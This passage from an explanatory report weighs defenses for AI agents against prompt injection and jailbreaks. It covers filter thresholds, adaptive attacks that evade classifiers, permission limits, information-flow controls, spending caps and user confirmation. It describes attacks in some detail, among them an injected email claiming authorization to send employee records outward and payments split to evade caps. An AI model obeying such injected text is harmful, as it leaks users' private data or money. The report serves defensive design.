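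|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summarizer | Both | No filter | Both | Both |
| Chatbot during a craze | Either | Both | Not possible | Either |
| Weapons misuse or email agent | Either | Either | Flag everything | Either |
| Agent with money | Either | B alone | Flag everything | Either |

The share of attackers who are experts doesn't affect the choice of filters here, but it greatly affects how much harm remains. For the agent with money, the cheapest design costs $174,000 a day when half of the attackers are experts and about $33,000 when 5% are.

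### The document summarizer

The summarizer reads files and writes summaries for employees, and it has no other tools. Most injections in these files are stray text copied from the web. A successful injection spoils a summary, which is annoying but rarely serious.

A novice attack is about 86,000 times as likely as a harmless document to trigger both filters, which is well above the cut-off of 4,600. It is only about 96 times as likely to trigger B without A, so the operator should act only when both filters flag a document. The operator can then leave out the suspicious passage and tell the employee, who can open the original.

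About 46% of the alarms would be real, but they wouldn't be worth reviewing one by one. Each $5 review would prevent less than $4 of harm on average, assuming the reviewer recognizes 80% of attacks and confirming an attack prevents one more like it. The operator could use a few reviews for a random audit and assign the rest of the team elsewhere.

Below about three attacks a day, running the filters costs more than the harm they prevent. Published guidance is consistent with this. Google Cloud recommends its default protections for "workflows where no malicious input is expected". Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) advises that ordinary tool use is enough when an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

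This design stops being suitable if the summarizer gets a tool for sending email. Suppose the tool raises the harm of an expert miss from $100 to $100,000. With one expert attack every ten days, B alone becomes the cheapest choice, and the daily cost rises from $48 to about $5,500. An operator should repeat the calculation whenever a system gets a new tool, even if its traffic and filters haven't changed.

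### The chatbot during a craze

Suppose a jailbreak template spreads on social media and one message in ten is now an attack. Most of the people trying it want a rude joke or a screenshot, so each attack the filter misses does little harm, but there are 100,000 attempts a day.

Letting either filter block now does the least total harm. A's false alarms affect about 9,000 people, but the two filters together miss only about 500 novice attacks a day, compared with nearly 5,000 for B alone. A can run first and block what it flags, which also cuts B's work by about a tenth. A short refusal is enough, since attackers know what they were attempting and harmless users can rephrase.

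Attackers copy most of these messages from a template, so reviewing individual alarms wastes reviewers' time. Each review would prevent about 73 cents of harm. Reviewers should instead read small samples of flagged and unflagged messages to check that the filters still recognize the template.

The blocking rule should change again when the craze ends. In this example, blocking a message when either filter flags it is cheapest if more than about 2% of messages are attacks. Using B alone is cheapest between about 1% and 2%, and blocking only when both filters agree is cheapest below about 1%. On an ordinary day with one attack per 1,000 messages, B alone would cost slightly more than having no filter, mostly because of its compute. The operator can prepare these settings in advance and switch when the attack rate in sampled traffic crosses each threshold.

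Where operators expect malicious use, Google Cloud recommends combining configurable filters, system instructions, a data-loss filter and a second Gemini model, which adds cost and delay. This combination suits a craze, when many unskilled attackers try jailbreaks. But Google Cloud's guidance also says a Gemini model used as a filter will miss harmful content only in "extremely rare" cases, which is too optimistic for skilled attackers. In tests by Kramár and colleagues at Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of cyberattack requests rewritten as stories.

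### Weapons misuse and the targeted email agent

Attacks are as rare here as in the summarizer's case, at ten per million messages, but half come from experts, and each successful expert attack does far more harm. The cut-off therefore falls from 4,600 to 0.6, so the operator should flag even messages that look no more suspicious than ordinary traffic on that topic.

Requiring both filters to flag an input would be a serious mistake here, because this design misses 88% of expert attacks, though it produces only 10 false alarms a day. On a dashboard showing precision, it would look like the best of the four designs, because a third of its alarms are real.

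Blocking a message when either filter flags it is the cheapest option in the table, but using B alone with a lower threshold might cost less. If B then caught 75% of expert attacks and 98% of novice ones while flagging 1% of harmless messages, it would cost about $40,000 a day, compared with $50,000 for the pair.

These loose thresholds make sense only with a mild action. A chatbot would fall back to a weaker model, and an email agent could hold a suspicious message until the user opens it. If the operator refused requests outright and each mistaken refusal cost $1, the pair of filters would still be the best option at ten attacks a day, but B alone would be better at one attack a day.

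Review is valuable here because finding one expert attacker can prevent the next attempt. Reviewers should read all of the roughly 15 messages a day that both filters flag. Most of the remaining review slots should go to the roughly 990 messages that only B flags, since reviewing one prevents about $58 of harm on average. Reviewing one of the nearly 10,000 messages that only A flags prevents about $1 of harm, which doesn't justify the $5 cost of a review. If the team also reserves 20 slots for a random sample of unflagged traffic, it can read about one in six of the messages that only B flags. For the email agent, reviewers should track the sender or the linked site instead of the account.

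Attacks would only have to double, to about 20 a day, before it became better to send every message on the topic to the weaker model. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

### The agent with money at stake

A public shopping or support agent attracts both casual and skilled fraudsters. In the example, 1 message in 100 is an attack, and each successful attack costs $100.

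Letting either filter stop a payment is cheapest above about 1,600 attacks a day. Below that, A's false alarms cost more than the extra attacks it catches would, so the operator should use B alone. The best response to a flagged payment is to pause it and ask for another check, since blocking a purchase loses the business a sale.

About 43% of the 19,000 daily alarms would be real attacks. Reviewing an alarm would prevent about $35 of loss, so a team that can do only 200 reviews is too small. Grouping alarms by the account receiving the money would help, because one decision can then settle a hundred cases.

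Even with the cheapest design, losses to expert attackers make up $160,000 of the $174,000 daily total. Better staffing and faster filters would barely reduce those losses. If attacks rose tenfold, closing the agent would be cheaper under the formula, since blocking every harmless message would cost $900,000 and leaving the agent open would cost about $1.6 million.

### When no threshold helps

Suppose experts learn to write attacks that get the same distribution of scores as harmless messages. Lowering the threshold to catch 10% of their attacks would then also flag 10% of harmless traffic, and lowering it further to catch 60% of attacks would flag 60% of harmless traffic. The likelihood ratio is 1 at every score, so the filter does no better than chance.

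Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the operator should then let everything through if the cut-off is above 1 and block everything if it is below 1. For expert attacks alone, the cut-off is about 2 for the agent with money, so its operator would leave the agent open and absorb the losses. The cut-off is about 0.7 for weapons misuse, so that operator would close the topic to everyone. Human review doesn't solve this, because reviewers reading 200 random messages a day would find one of the weapons setting's five daily expert attacks about once every 1,000 days.

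Injections can come close to this point because a skilled attacker doesn't have to write anything that looks like an instruction. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses with an automated attacker that learned only whether its injections had worked and wrote one new version in each of six rounds. The injection filter PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed test set with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, but 28% of the adaptive attacker's attempts succeeded.

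The user's request made a large difference. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had left to outside text:

- Some requests gave the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user had typed.
- Others named the action but left details such as an amount or payee in a file.
- The most open ones told the agent to do whatever a document asked, such as completing a to-do list on a web page.

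With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time on the fully specified tasks and 54% of the time on the most open ones. When a user asks the agent to follow a list, a malicious entry can look exactly like a legitimate one.

The same attacker succeeded 52% of the time against an agent with no defense, so PIGuard still prevented nearly half of its successes. But PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut the agent's success on harmless tasks by a quarter to a half, and lowering their thresholds would have cut it further.

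OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly concludes from reported attacks that filters that classify incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. One such attack, an email reported in 2025, claimed that the user's assistant had full authorization to look up employee records and submit them to an outside site. It worked in 50% of OpenAI's tests.

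An operator can test how well the filter separates skilled attacks from harmless text by having red-teamers study the filter and then write attacks. The operator compares the attacks' scores with those of harmless text from the same source. If the AUC is near 0.5, the filter does little better than chance, so adjusting the threshold won't help and the money is better spent on limiting what a successful attack can do.

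### Fewer permissions

Limiting an agent's tools makes attacks less likely to succeed, even when nobody notices them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this by running an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can strictly control what each program may access. Injections in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 46% to 49% of the time when the agent had every tool, and 6% to 7% of the time when it had only the tools each task needed. The test was favorable because each list of tools came from the benchmark's own solutions. A developer would have to predict what users will ask for, and would grant too much or too little.

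Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An email agent has all three properties: it reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to private data, and can send mail. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or require a person to approve drafts to untrusted recipients, but each restriction makes it less useful. In Meta's other examples, a web research agent can browse freely if it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins, and a coding agent can have access to production systems if it reads only material from trusted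 authors.

The rule reduces the worst outcomes but doesn't make the remaining combinations safe. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel said that attacks have worked with only two of the properties present. A public support bot without private data can still issue a refund it shouldn't. Fogel also described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it included the commands the attack needed.

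For the agent with money, an obvious safeguard is a spending cap. OpenAI compares agents to customer service staff, who are sometimes fooled and so work with a system that caps their refunds. The cap has to cover total spending as well as each payment. In the simulations from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a total limit and never succeeded with one.

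Restricting tools doesn't help in the weapons setting, where the answer itself is harmful. The closest equivalents there are fallback and verified access.

### Separating untrusted text from actions

Some agents need private data, outside text and powerful tools for the same task. Their developers can still prevent the outside text from determining which actions the agent takes.

FIDES, an experimental part of Microsoft's software for building agents, does this with labels. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts public bug reports, and one report contains hidden instructions to post the project's passwords. FIDES labels the report untrusted when the agent reads it and labels the password file private. The model may still follow the instructions and open the file, but the tool that posts comments accepts only public information, so the system blocks the post or asks a person to approve it.

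This protection works however cleverly the attacker writes, provided the labels are correct. If the developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public. FIDES also errs toward blocking, because after one untrusted report enters the conversation, everything that follows counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report. A stricter setting hides untrusted text from the main model and gives it to a second model without tools. This adds a model call and leaves the agent working from summaries.

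CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, goes further by having the model write a program from the user's request and an interpreter track where every value came from as the program runs. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested both CaMeL and a simpler design of their own on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Before the agent reads outside text, CapLite fixes the list of actions that change anything. It then allows an action only if the user's request stated the recipient, amount or other crucial detail.

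| | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 94,000 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,000 |

Both designs stopped almost every attack but lost more than half of the agent's usefulness. Part of the loss came from using small models, which often failed to write a program CaMeL could run or left a necessary step out of CapLite's plan. Larger models should lose less, but Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced success on harmless tasks more than any other defense they tested on four of their five models. CaMeL is also slow, averaging 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *AttriGuard* (2026), more than ten times as long as an agent without a defense.

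The cost formula can be used to calculate how many harmless tasks a control can break and still be worth using. Suppose each message to the agent with money is one task, and a task that fails because of a control costs $1, the same as a false positive. A control that stopped every attack would then be cheaper than the two filters if it broke fewer than about 18% of harmless tasks. CaMeL and CapLite broke 31% to 35% in these tests, so they would cost more than the filters.

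Progent, a less strict control, might do better. It checks each tool call against a policy the model writes for the task. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it lowered task performance by at most 7 percentage points. It cut the adaptive attacker's success with GPT-4o-mini from 52.4% to 7.7%. If it removed the same share of the attacks that get past filter B, B and Progent together would cost about $104,000 a day, compared with $174,000 for the two filters. Nobody has measured that combination, but the same reduction is plausible because B checks text and Progent checks actions.

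Progent's results don't carry over to every agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that run shell commands, and neither clearly reduced attack success. The adapted Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A single shell command can do almost anything, which probably makes it harder to write a policy that permits the task but not the attack.

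Open-ended tasks are the hardest to protect without preventing the agent from doing them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defenses and found that most can't support tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. For example, an agent restricted to the user's stated request can't complete a to-do list, because the request doesn't state the items on it. Users can avoid some of this problem by making narrower requests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises people to give agents explicit instructions instead of telling them to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

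Containing the damage after a bad action can disrupt the agent's work much less. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a system that stops only the offending process or network connection and lets the agent continue. The system reduced task completion by 0.7 percentage points on average. Isolated environments also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, and that tasks requiring network access are a particular problem.

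### Confirming irreversible steps

Asking the user before an irreversible action preserves more of an agent's abilities. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email but leaves the user to approve and send it (Microsoft, 2025). Google's browser agent asks before it visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). A separate model also checks each action against the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't influence it directly. Google says it still has to tune these controls to reduce unnecessary friction.

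People supervising an agent often approve actions they shouldn't. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked. People who judged every action let through about 40% of those 7. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw fewer prompts but let through about 60%, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the action when asked.

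Showing fewer prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the system prompted them only about amounts and new payees, 31% of sessions ended in a successful attack, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without a prompt.

The agent with money can combine confirmation with a spending cap. Suppose it may spend up to $20 in total without asking, and 2% of harmless messages lead to a larger payment that takes the user 10 cents' worth of effort to confirm. If users rejected every fraudulent payment they were asked to confirm, an attacker could get at most $20, and the daily cost with both filters would fall from $174,000 to about $46,000. If users approved 40% of these payments, as Yan's participants did with overreaching actions, attackers would do better to ask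 for the full $100. The daily cost would then be about $79,000, still less than half the original. Using the cap without any filter would cost at least $202,000 a day, so the operator should keep the filters.

### Stricter limits for people at higher risk

Expert attackers targeting the email agent are unlikely to choose victims at random. If all five of their daily attacks target the same 1% of users, the operator can apply the costly controls only to that group. If the controls break 30% of tasks and each broken task costs $1, applying them to everyone would cost about $300,000 a day, far more than the $48,000 of expert harm that gets past the filters, while applying them to the 1% would cost about $3,000 a day.

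OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a choice like this. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for people such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it. Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that an injected instruction can't send private data to an attacker's site. Users who turn it on also lose Agent Mode, Deep Research, live connections to other services, and file downloads.

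Even with these restrictions, an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can change what the model writes. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports OpenAI's warning that data could still leak through apps that remain enabled. Voluntary settings also protect only people who know they are targets. An operator could suggest the mode to users whose mail contains unusual injections, but would miss users whose attackers evade every filter.
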